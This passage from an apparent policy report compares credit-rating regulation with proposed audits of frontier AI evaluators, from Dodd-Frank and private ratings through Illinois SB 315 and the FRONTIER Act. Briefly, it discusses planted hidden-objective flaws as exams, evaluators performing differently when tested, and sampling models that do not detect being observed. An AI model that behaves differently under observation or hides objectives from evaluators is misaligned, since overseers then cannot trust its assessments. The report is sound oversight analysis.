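For decades, American agencies defended themselves in court by arguing that ratings were opinions. The First Amendment strongly protects opinions on public matters, and some courts treated a published rating much like a newspaper editorial. Judges were less sympathetic when an agency had given its rating only to selected investors, and in 2009 a federal court in New York let investors proceed with a case over such ratings.

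Congress tried to make the agencies easier to sue in 2010, but the change failed almost immediately:

1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an expert whose work appears in the registration documents for a public bond sale must consent in writing. If the work is materially misleading, investors can sue the expert without proving intent, though the expert can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably.
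2. An SEC rule from the early 1980s exempted registered agencies' ratings from this liability.
3. Dodd-Frank repealed the exemption in July 2010.
4. The agencies refused to let issuers cite their ratings in the documents.
5. The SEC's rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose those ratings if the sale depended on them. Issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent, and the public market for new deals stalled.
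6. The day after Dodd-Frank became law, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. The promise lasted six months at first. In November, the staff extended it indefinitely.

The exemption was gone, but agencies could avoid the new liability by withholding consent, and issuers could still use the ratings to sell bonds. Bradshaw describes Dodd-Frank's attempts to expand liability as "almost immediately neutered".

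The SEC gave way because issuers couldn't easily do without the agencies. If a government requires a private assessor's verdict, it needs a plan in case every qualified assessor refuses the terms. It could have a public body ready to do the work, or require assessors to accept liability before it licenses them.

The government had more success with fraud claims. In 2013, the Justice Department sued S&P for misleading investors by calling its ratings independent and objective. S&P argued that these descriptions were too general for anyone to rely on, but the judge let the case continue. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, without admitting that it broke the law. Moody's settled similar claims for almost $864 million in 2017 and promised to keep measures separating its business staff from its analysts.

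These penalties were serious by the industry's standards. S&P's equaled about five months of its 2023 ratings revenue, and Moody's equaled three to four months of its own. But the settlements came eight to ten years after the downgrades began, and together they amounted to about 0.5% of the $420 billion that Cordell and colleagues expected investors to lose on mortgage CDOs, though ratings were not the only cause of those losses. An agency in 2006 could reasonably have expected the profits from lenient ratings to arrive long before any penalty.

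The fraud cases suggest that it would be sensible to hold AI evaluators liable for misrepresenting the tests they ran or concealing a payment. A court can decide whether an evaluator did either of these more easily than whether it should have foreseen a model's behavior. Liability for such deception would also leave evaluators freer to give an honest verdict that might prove wrong.

### Did ratings improve after Dodd-Frank?

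Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the law passed in July 2010. Their data covered ratings by Moody's, S&P and Fitch from January 2006 to May 2012. They looked at three things:

- **The level of ratings.** After Dodd-Frank, bonds received lower ratings than the issuers' finances and the state of the economy would previously have implied.
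- **False warnings.** The agencies gave more speculative-grade ratings to bonds that did not default within a year.
- **Market reactions.** Bond and share prices moved less after a downgrade, which suggests that downgrades told investors less than before.

After years of inflated ratings, an agency can become stricter without becoming more accurate. For example, an agency might rate 1,000 companies, 20 of which will default within a year. At first it rates 200 companies speculative, including 16 of the 20. It then becomes more cautious and rates 300 speculative, including 17 of the 20. The agency catches one more default but issues 99 more false warnings, and the share of its warnings that are correct falls from 8% to under 6%.

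Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting themselves. A high rating on a bond that defaults can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, while an unnecessarily low rating rarely does. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. They argue that Moody's and S&P had more reason to guard their reputations there.

This is fairly good evidence that the threat of punishment can make assessors too cautious. An AI evaluator that could be sued for every danger it missed, but never for a false alarm, would also have a reason to flag nearly every model, and developers would then learn little from a warning.

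But we can learn less from the study about Dodd-Frank as a whole. The law applied to all three agencies at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The economy was also recovering, and when fewer companies default, more warnings turn out false. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions, but the crisis was so unusual that these controls may have been incomplete. The data end in 2012, before the SEC adopted many of its detailed rules in 2014. And the study covers corporate bonds, whose ratings had held up much better than those of mortgage securities.

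A later, more encouraging study, *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2017), found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, even though debt markets relied on them less. The two studies use different periods and measures, so both could be right. For example, an agency might rank companies more accurately overall while its individual downgrades surprise investors less. Neither study can separate the effect of inspections from the effects of liability or the agencies' own embarrassment.

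### Three agencies still dominate

Congress also wanted more competition. The big three's share of all ratings by registered agencies fell from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.2% at the end of 2023. The SEC staff report shows that newcomers have done much better in some markets than in others.

| What the agencies rate | Big three's share of ratings, end of 2023 | Largest other agency |
|---|---|---|
| Government debt | 98.9% | KBRA, 0.6% |
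| Banks and other financial institutions | 88.6% | DBRS, 5.9% |
| Companies | 86.4% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% | DBRS, 22.9% |
| Insurance companies | 58.6% | AM Best, 33.4% |

The DBRS figure for asset-backed securities partly reflects a change in how the agency classifies its ratings. Even so, smaller agencies are now serious competitors in structured finance. In 2023, KBRA rated every new American deal of one common type, backed by a pool of many commercial mortgages. But the big three still earned 91.9% of the agencies' total revenue that year.

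The pattern is similar in Britain. The FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* puts the big three's combined share at about 92%, almost the same as in 2021. Under British rules inherited from the EU, an issuer that hires several agencies must consider a small one, but evidently few choose one.

Contracts help explain why competition is weakest in corporate bonds. Sibthorpe, in *Finishing What Congress Started*, reports that S&P's iBoxx bond indexes accept only the big three's ratings, and many investment funds have similar rules. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, accepts only the big three in several programs. S&P rated 94% of the 5,588 investment-grade corporate bonds in Sibthorpe's sample, and Moody's rated almost 99%. Although Sibthorpe works for Morningstar DBRS, which would gain if these restrictions disappeared, the restrictions do exist.

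Such rules survive without government support. An issuer chooses Moody's because investors require it, and investors require it partly because nearly every bond already has a Moody's rating. An AI evaluator could become just as entrenched if large customers or insurers named it in their contracts, even if no law mentioned it.

### Private ratings for insurers

State insurance rules offer the clearest recent example of what can happen when regulators rely on ratings. An American insurer needs less capital for a loan with a good rating, and an unrated loan may count as the riskiest kind. Many insurers now lend directly to companies whose debt has no public rating. For these loans they use private ratings, which the agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors.

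Private ratings are spreading quickly. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, reviewed 8,229 filings with private ratings in 2024, up from 3,879 in 2023. Those filings made up 42% of all it reviewed in 2024, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use.

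The NAIC's own analysts also grade some of these investments. A 2024 NAIC study found that private ratings averaged 2.7 notches higher than its analysts' grades. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BBB to BBB-. The gap was 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. These figures come from Financial Times articles that Scope Ratings (2026), a German competitor, submitted to ESMA.

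The study also followed 109 investments that moved from an NAIC grade to a private rating in 2023. About 80% got a higher grade and 4% a lower one. This is consistent with insurers shopping for ratings, because an insurer has little reason to pay for a new rating unless it expects a better one. The comparison doesn't show which grade was right.

KBRA called the study "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch, which had cited it, of misleading the market to win business. The NAIC withdrew the study in May 2025 to clarify its analysis and had not published a new version by late October. Even if its figures are right, the study is weaker evidence against small agencies than the 3-notch gap suggests, because the large agencies' ratings were also well above the NAIC's grades. Only about one notch separated the two groups of agencies, and the groups may have rated different kinds of loans.

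Egan-Jones has attracted the most suspicion. In 2024, its staff of about 20 analysts issued more than 3,600 ratings, or roughly one per analyst every day and a half. The firm replied that many were updates or narrower ratings for subscribers, and that analysts had more than 13 days on average for a new deal. It also said that investors, not issuers, paid for most of its work. According to the firm, fewer of its privately rated loans had defaulted than its ratings implied, and its public ratings were on average within 0.19 notches of another major agency's.

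Comparing public ratings is useful, but it doesn't settle a dispute about private ones. A few years of low defaults can't show how the loans would perform in a recession. Having investors pay for ratings also offers little protection here, because an insurer that needs less capital when a rating is high wants a high rating, as an issuer does.

Private ratings are a good reason for concern even if most are accurate, because they are hard to check. Investors and journalists can challenge a public rating, and researchers can later compare it with what happened. Absolute Strategy Research, an investment research firm, estimated that US life insurers would need $30 billion to $35 billion more capital if private ratings matched the NAIC's grades. Several agencies say they would happily publish their private ratings, and KBRA says it would welcome full regulation of them. The same concern applies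 to an AI evaluation that only the developer and a regulator see.

Regulators have begun to respond. In 2024 the NAIC adopted a process for replacing ratings it considers unreasonable, and it may start checking the agencies too. It now accepts any agency registered with the SEC, even though the SEC doesn't judge rating quality. The NAIC has warned that this may amount to "blind reliance". EU rating rules exclude private ratings, but ESMA asked for evidence about them in 2026. Britain already forbids insurers to substitute private ratings for their own assessment.

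### What each reform achieved

| Reform | Result so far | Effect on the accuracy of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gave the SEC a way to refuse weak applicants, but made entry slower | Not measured |
| Yearly inspections | Better records and fewer reported breaches | Not measured |
| Separating sales from analysis | Fewer reported breaches, though some pressure remains | Not measured |
| 10% limit on one client's revenue | Enforced against Egan-Jones, relaxed for two earlier newcomers | Not measured |
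| Look-back reviews of departing analysts | In force, with mixed evidence on how much such moves distort ratings | Not measured |
| Removing ratings from federal rules | Largely complete, but state rules and private contracts still use them | Not measured |
| Liability as experts | Agencies avoided it by refusing consent, and the SEC suspended the disclosure rule | Possibly negative, if the threat made agencies too cautious |
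| Fraud lawsuits | Large settlements, many years late | Not measured |
| Rotation in the EU | Applied to a product that had almost disappeared | No real test |

The last column has so few entries partly because governments introduced most of these reforms for every agency at about the same time, which left no comparison group. A government that regulates AI evaluators could avoid this by introducing a rule in stages. For instance, it could randomly choose which assessments an official team will repeat in the first year, and compare the evaluators' error rates with and without the prospect of a recheck. Because there are only a few developers, it would need to randomize individual tests within each assessment to get enough data.

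## How can anyone tell whether an assessor is accurate?

Given enough time, anyone can score a rating agency by counting how many borrowers in each grade defaulted. Nobody can yet score AI evaluators this way, because there are too few frontier models and serious failures are too rare. An audit system can test evaluators in other ways, such as planting flaws for them to find, but each test misses some kinds of error.

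### How to score a rating agency

Suppose an agency grades 100 companies at the start of a year, and ten of them default by the end of the year. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Grade | Companies | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Middle | 30 | 2 | 6.7% |
| Low | 20 | 7 | 35% |

The default rate rises as the grade falls, as it should. The accuracy ratio, which S&P calls the Gini ratio, condenses that ordering into one number. To calculate it, pair each of the ten companies that defaulted with each of the 90 that survived, which makes 900 pairs. The defaulter had the lower grade in 637 pairs, the higher grade in 67 and the same grade in 196. The ratio is

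(637 − 67) / 900 ≈ 63%.

An agency that graded at random would score about 0%, and one that ranked every defaulter below every survivor would score 100%. S&P calculates the score from areas on a graph instead, which gives essentially the same result.

The ratio depends only on the order of the grades. If this agency had named its grades AAA, AA and A, it would still score 63%, even though more than a third of its A companies defaulted within a year. Anyone judging an agency therefore needs the default rates as well.

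Agencies also publish transition tables, which show where the companies in each grade ended up. If 44 of the 50 high-grade companies kept their grade, four fell to middle, one fell to low and one defaulted, the first row would read 88%, 8%, 2% and 2%. Many steep falls suggest that the agency notices trouble late. But the agency decides most of the entries, so one that never corrected a mistaken grade would have a very stable table. KBRA's *Global Rating Stability and Transition Study* reports that over one-year periods between 2011 and 2025, 8.1% of its ratings rose and 2.3% fell. Ratings may have risen more often than fallen because KBRA's first grades were cautious, because its later ones were generous, or because borrowers had good years.

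### A good record and a bad one

S&P's corporate ratings have a good record. *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (Serino and Kraemer, 2025), S&P's own annual study, covers 1981 to 2024. On average, 0.14% of BBB companies defaulted within a year, compared with 0.56% of BB companies, 2.93% of B companies and 26% of those rated CCC or lower. No company rated AAA at the start of a year defaulted during that year.

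In 2024, 130 of the 6,815 companies that S&P rated at the start of the year defaulted. Of the 130, 97 were in the lowest category and only one was investment grade. The accuracy ratio was 89.4%, above the one-year average of 82.9%. Over seven years the average drops to 69.2%, because a company's prospects can change a great deal in that time. Outsiders can roughly check the 2024 figure using the published counts for the seven broad grades, which give a ratio of about 88%. The finer steps within each grade may explain the difference.

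One failure is weak evidence against a rating agency, because even a good record includes surprises. Silicon Valley Bank had a BBB+ rating a year before it failed in March 2023. In autumn 2026, S&P cut Paraguay's Ueno Bank from BB straight to default after the central bank intervened (S&P Global, 2026). Some defaults are expected at that rating. S&P rated 1,190 companies BB at the start of 2024, and at the average default rate, about seven of them would default in a year.

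One good year is also weak evidence that a rating agency is accurate. Only 0.25% of companies rated B defaulted in 2007, but 10.87% did in 2009. According to S&P Global, defaults fell 19% in 2025, and the 2026 count was 91 when Ueno was downgraded, compared with 100 at the same point a year earlier. This decline could make an agency look better even if its work hasn't improved.

Structured securities have a much worse record. The table combines Serino and Kraemer's corporate figures with those of S&P Global Ratings for structured securities.

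| Starting grade | Companies defaulting within five years, 1981–2024 | Structured securities defaulting within five years, 1976–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.34% | 3.53% |
| AA | 0.28% | 7.84% |
| A | 0.41% | 10.86% |
| BBB | 1.42% | 17.68% |
| BB | 6.00% | 22.38% |
| B | 16.37% | 32.02% |
| CCC | 48.18% | 45.78% |

S&P's methods for the two columns differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the gaps in the higher grades. The CCC row for companies also includes lower grades. Structured securities with lower ratings defaulted more often, as they should, but AAA securities defaulted about ten times as often as AAA companies, and more often than BBB companies. Two more years of data hardly changed the default rate for AAA structured securities, which S&P Global puts at 3.49% through 2024.

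Most of the damage came from securities issued in just a few years. Structured securities issued in 2006 defaulted at an average rate of 9.7% a year, and those issued in 2007 at 10.5%. For securities issued in each year from 2010 to 2021, the average annual rate through the end of 2022 was 0.3% or less. Better ratings may partly explain the drop, but so may safer loans, and the newer securities had not been through another housing crash.

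The total number of defaults doesn't show whether ratings were accurate. S&P Global Ratings reported that 911 structured securities defaulted in 2024, up from 159 in 2022. If most of them had been rated CCC, their ratings had already indicated a high risk of default.

### Why this doesn't work yet for AI

Suppose an evaluator has approved n models and none has caused a serious failure. The reasoning is the same as for a safeguard that has survived n attacks. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is

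p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Approved models, none of which failed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An evaluator with 30 clean approvals might be excellent, or nearly one in ten of the models it approves might be dangerous. At 12 approvals a year, it would need 250 years to reach the 3,000 approvals in the last row. By contrast, none of the 1,399 companies that S&P rated A at the start of 2024 defaulted that year. The same formula puts the upper limit on their default rate at about 0.2%, using a single year of data.

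Even these limits are too low for AI, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent and comparable. Models from the same developer share training methods and safeguards, so one hidden weakness could affect them all. If 30 approvals amount to only ten independent cases, the limit rises from 9.5% to 26%. Newer models can also do more than older ones, so a clean record on last year's models may not predict accuracy on this year's.

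Developers replace models within months, often before a slow-moving harm would appear. They also change safeguards after the evaluator has reported. If something goes wrong after a developer loosens a filter, the evaluator may still have been right about the system it tested. Tightening the filter may prevent anyone from discovering that the evaluator missed a danger.

Good warnings can also look like false alarms. If an evaluator reports that a model could help someone make a weapon, and the developer fixes the problem, nobody can tell from the absence of harm alone whether the warning was necessary.

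Outsiders do only a minority of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal. The other 166 or so average about two per card, and the same outside evaluators appear repeatedly.

### Planted flaws and second opinions

An examiner can plant flaws in models, as Anthropic did in its 2025 hidden-objective experiment, and count how many an evaluator finds. The examiner can repeat the test as often as the budget allows, without waiting for a disaster.

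But a small exam gives an imprecise score. If an evaluator finds eight of ten planted flaws, its true detection rate might be as low as 49%, at 95% confidence. The examiner also has to include models without flaws, since an evaluator could otherwise get full marks by reporting flaws in every model. Even an evaluator with a perfect score may miss flaws that arise in ordinary training. It might also prepare for the exam or work harder than usual, unless the examiner can include the test model in the evaluator's ordinary work without its knowledge.

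Two assessors who work separately on the same model can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose the first finds 12 problems and the second finds ten, six of which the first also found. The second assessor has rediscovered half of the first one's list. If it finds about half of all problems, there must be about 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

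This estimate will be too low if both assessors tend to find the same easy problems. If they share eight findings instead of six, the estimated total falls to 15 and the estimated number missed falls to one, though the real total may not have changed.

The assessors also have to be separate in practice. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about a model's critical abilities and safeguards. That confirmation is much weaker evidence if the outsider has seen the developer's answer first. Two teams of assessors working inside one company may also grow fond of the same colleagues. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors alongside staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

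The double-blind pilot at Google in 2026 came close to a real comparison of assessors, because two institutes tested the same model. But they used different questions, which might explain any difference in their results.

### Rechecks and file reviews

A second team can rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests without saying in advance which ones, as engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. If the evaluator scored 5% of its tests wrongly, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

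Rechecks are good at exposing careless scoring and invented results, but not a bad method, because the second team repeats it. If the original tests don't cover a dangerous skill, a perfect rerun will miss it too. AI models also vary from one attempt to the next, so the second team needs to run each task several times before concluding that the first team made an error.

The developer must also keep the tested version available. Retesting only the latest version is useful, but it doesn't directly check the evaluator's findings about the earlier one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that verification organizations retest a system after a company fixes a problem and check that the fix hasn't broken something else. If an attack worked before the fix and fails afterward, the evaluator's original finding was probably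 real.

A supervisor can review an evaluator's files, including the raw results, discarded tests and reasons for each judgment. The SEC's examiners can't judge the ratings themselves, but a supervisor of AI evaluators would need the power and expertise to say that a carefully documented conclusion was wrong.

File reviews matter most when the public report leaves things out. METR received nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, and didn't need their approval to publish. Yet the report omits some supporting context without marking each omission, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Only someone with the full file could check whether that context supports the conclusions. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes giving the full record, including confidential parts, to the body that oversees the evaluators.

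### Forecasts and later incidents

Evaluators could attach probabilities to their verdicts and let others score them later. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an evaluator that always says 50% scores 0.25.

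METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This finding could be scored as a forecast only if METR named a measure, a threshold and a probability, and Anthropic released the measurement in late 2027.

It takes many forecasts to measure an evaluator's accuracy. If an evaluator gives 20 separate events an 80% chance each, about 16 should happen, but anything from 13 to 19 would not be surprising. Forecasts of catastrophes matter most, but they are the hardest to score because catastrophes are rare. An evaluator that is good at predicting benchmark results may still be bad at judging whether a model would deceive its users. Evaluators who choose their own questions will also be tempted to choose easy ones.

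Comparing an assessor's verdicts with later incidents tests what people care about, but the data are poor. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public cases of AI agents failing, and separates actual harm from mere demonstrations of ability. It doesn't support rankings of companies or estimates of risk, because public reports rarely show how much people used each system. For example, a model that causes two incidents in ten million tasks has fewer incidents than one that causes ten in a billion, but its incident rate per task is 20 times as high.

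Companies may also keep incidents secret, which makes their evaluators look more accurate. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Samples of real use could provide both the incidents and the amount of use in which they occurred. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objected that sampling real use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. That limitation is serious for preventing harm, but it matters much less for checking whether past verdicts were accurate.

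### Did companies act on what evaluators found?

An accurate finding does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three coauthors published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies and governments had responded to evaluations. It identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

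They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly credited the finding.

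The study found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. It documents some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include problems that companies fixed. A developer may repair a weakness without saying so, or announce the repair without crediting the evaluator, and it has a good reason to keep quiet about a security hole. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. The sample also consists of published reports, so it may miss cases where an evaluator warned a company privately and the company fixed the problem before release. Evaluators may well have the most influence in those cases.

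A documented response doesn't prove influence either, since a company could credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned. The study also doesn't measure whether the findings were correct, because companies can ignore true findings and act on mistaken ones. It does make a strong case that the public can't currently check. The Belfer Center paper recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the fixes, as in industries such as drugs and transportation.

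### What to require now, and what to keep for later

An audit system could require random rechecks and file reviews immediately, because both use material that a competent evaluator should already have. It could also require evaluators to take an exam with planted flaws before they are licensed, and again each year with new flaws. Assigning two separate assessors to every test would be wasteful while qualified people are scarce, but it makes sense for the verdicts where a mistake could do the most harm. Adding forecasts would take almost no extra work. Ranking evaluators by incidents should wait until there are reliable figures on how much people use each model.

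Someone will eventually have enough cases to attempt a default study for AI, but only if evaluators and developers keep the right records from the start:

- the verdict, with its date, the period it covers, a probability and a definition of failure fixed in advance
- the exact model and safeguards that the evaluator tested, with every later change and its date
- results both with and without safeguards, since *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* shows that either set alone can mislead
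- raw outputs and scores, including those from tests the evaluator dropped
- every assessment that began, even if the developer ended it or blocked the report
- the developer's response to each finding, and the result of any retest
- incidents and near misses, along with the amount of use

The list includes unfinished assessments because a record can improve when difficult cases drop out of it. Of the 145 companies in S&P's default count for 2024, six were no longer rated when the year began, so their defaults didn't count against any grade that year. Serino and Kraemer disclose this, so readers can allow for it. An AI evaluator would need to make the same disclosure about developers that left before their assessments were finished.

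Most of these records are too sensitive to publish right away, so a supervisor would probably have to hold them. It could publish the scores much sooner. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests sharing trends in evaluators' performance in anonymous, aggregate form, which would help the field find its common mistakes. But a customer choosing between two evaluators needs to know which one missed the planted flaws, so the published exam results should name the evaluators.

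## How do the audit rules and proposals of 2026 compare with the rating record?

Nearly every AI audit scheme that governments adopted or proposed in 2026 lets the developer choose and pay its assessor, as issuers do with rating agencies. Most of the schemes avoid another mistake made with credit ratings by giving the developer little or no legal benefit for a favorable verdict. The most ambitious scheme is a US House bill that would let a federal official judge assessors' methods, a power the SEC still lacks over rating agencies.

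### Six questions for each scheme

The table compares the schemes on six points that mattered for ratings. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because it would create two separate reviews. California's SB 813 is shown as its sponsor introduced it in 2025.

| Scheme | What the assessor may see | Who chooses and pays | What the public gets | Who supervises the assessor | Who is liable | Legal benefit of a good verdict |
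|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Records needed to check compliance | Developer, with no shared financial interests or results-based pay | Summary and redacted report | No dedicated body | Developer, for fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Developer, with the same limits | Summary and redacted report | No dedicated body | Developer, for fines of up to $1 million a day | None |
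| FRONTIER Act, IVO review (bill) | The same, on a continuing basis | Developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Summary and redacted report | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Developer as above; the IVO is almost immune | None, though a bad verdict can lead to an emergency order |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Undefined | Developer | No promise; reports go to a board committee | Nobody | Nobody | None |
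| EU code of practice (voluntary, under a binding law) | "Adequate" access, including versions with fewer safeguards | Developer | Summaries, where needed | No dedicated body | Developer, under the AI Act | Following the code helps show compliance with the AI Act |
| US government testing before release (voluntary) | The model, up to 30 days before release | Government | Little, since the threshold is classified | The government itself | Nobody | None |
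| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Whatever the assessor's approved plan requires | Developer, from a list of approved assessors | Yearly aggregate report | State attorney general | Developer, with a defense if certified | Protection in some injury lawsuits |

Some assessors check only whether a developer follows its own safety policy, while others also judge whether the policy is good enough. The table leaves out this difference, which may matter more than any it includes. A developer that writes a lax policy and follows it will pass a compliance check. Similarly, a rating agency in 2006 could have applied its method perfectly and still assumed that house prices would keep rising. The Illinois audits, the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits and the White House accord are all compliance checks, while the FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have to judge the policy itself.

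### Illinois requires yearly audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, as otherwise much like the laws in California and New York. A large developer must publish a framework (its policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks) and hire an independent third party each year to check that it complies. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

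The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Its audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The developer and its auditor may not hold financial interests in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. These rules address the most obvious conflicts, such as that of the rating analyst who voted on an issuer whose securities the analyst owned. They may not stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, because it is unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest. The Indian data suggest that rating agencies are more lenient toward issuers that buy other services from them. The auditor also has a reason to be lenient because the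 developer will be hiring again next year.

The developer must publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report, so it can't simply withhold a bad one. Before hiring an auditor, though, it could still ask several firms how they would interpret its framework and choose the most lenient, much as arrangers did with free preliminary opinions from rating agencies.

SB 315 gives the state no explicit right to the unredacted report. A copy should exist, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on keeping audit results. The attorney general might obtain it during an investigation, but without routine access, no official can check whether the redactions are fair. Two California bills on chatbots and children would have auditors send their reports directly to the attorney general, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026). By early August, one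 had passed the Assembly and the other the Senate.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, and private parties have no right to sue under it, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. For the smallest company that needs an audit, the maximum fine equals 0.2% of a year's revenue, or 0.6% for repeat violations. The fines are trivial for the biggest developers, so an unfavorable published report would probably hurt them more.

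Supporters of the Illinois law mainly argue that the state shouldn't wait for a disaster. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the sponsor says the law puts safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. The law may also reach well beyond Illinois, because developers rarely build a separate model for one state. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together have become a de facto national standard.

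California's SB 53 does not require audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Ziosi argues that this produces evidence for better laws later, but that California will need stronger evaluators. The plan is reasonable if the evidence arrives in time, but the studies that exposed the worst credit rating practices came out after the crash.

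### The FRONTIER Act and the companies it would cover

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a US House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would bring audits and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) into federal law. It sorts companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations by their finances over the previous 36 months.

| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
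|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a framework and have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed IVO |

A company must pass both financial tests to move up a category. A startup that had spent $9 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would therefore not be required to have an audit or an IVO, however dangerous its models were. Although revenue is a sensible way to judge whether a company can afford an audit, it is a poor guide to how much its models need one.

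The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. This could become a problem as training gets more efficient. If a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today needed only a tenth as many in two years, an equally capable model trained then would fall outside the law, and Congress would have to act to cover it.

The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois but specifies the auditor's access in more detail. The auditor is entitled to all the information it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, staff and systems, but the developer may require the auditor to work on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The report must describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and a lead auditor must sign it.

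The text is inconsistent about what officials may see. One paragraph gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access to a redacted audit report, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The Attorney General apparently would not see the unredacted version.

### How an IVO review would work

An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, management and safeguards are adequate. Its review covers models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. The procedure is as follows:

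1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report must describe any important limits on its access.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing how it has responded, or intends to respond, to the recommended fixes.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
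4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the IVO later decides that a favorable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.
6. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

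The first step improves on how rating agencies and most AI evaluators have worked, because a developer can't block a report that the government already has. The fifth step guards against outdated judgments like the mortgage ratings of 2006 and 2007.

The bill also lets federal or participating state officials ask the Under Secretary to decide whether a redaction in an IVO report is too broad, and the Under Secretary can read the full text to do so. The IVO has no explicit right to request this review, although it knows best what the redaction hides.

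Under the bill, developers would have to answer findings on a schedule. Most developers in the Belfer Center's study left no public record of a response. But the bill doesn't clearly require developers to make the fixes, so one could meet the 14-day deadline with a letter declining every recommendation. The IVO would then call the response inadequate, and readers of the redacted report might learn of the dispute. Much depends on regulations that don't yet exist, because the Under Secretary could make some fixes compulsory.

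### What would count as safe enough

The IVO's verdict depends on an unusual standard. A model's safeguards are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. For a single possible disaster, this amounts to something like

B > p × L,

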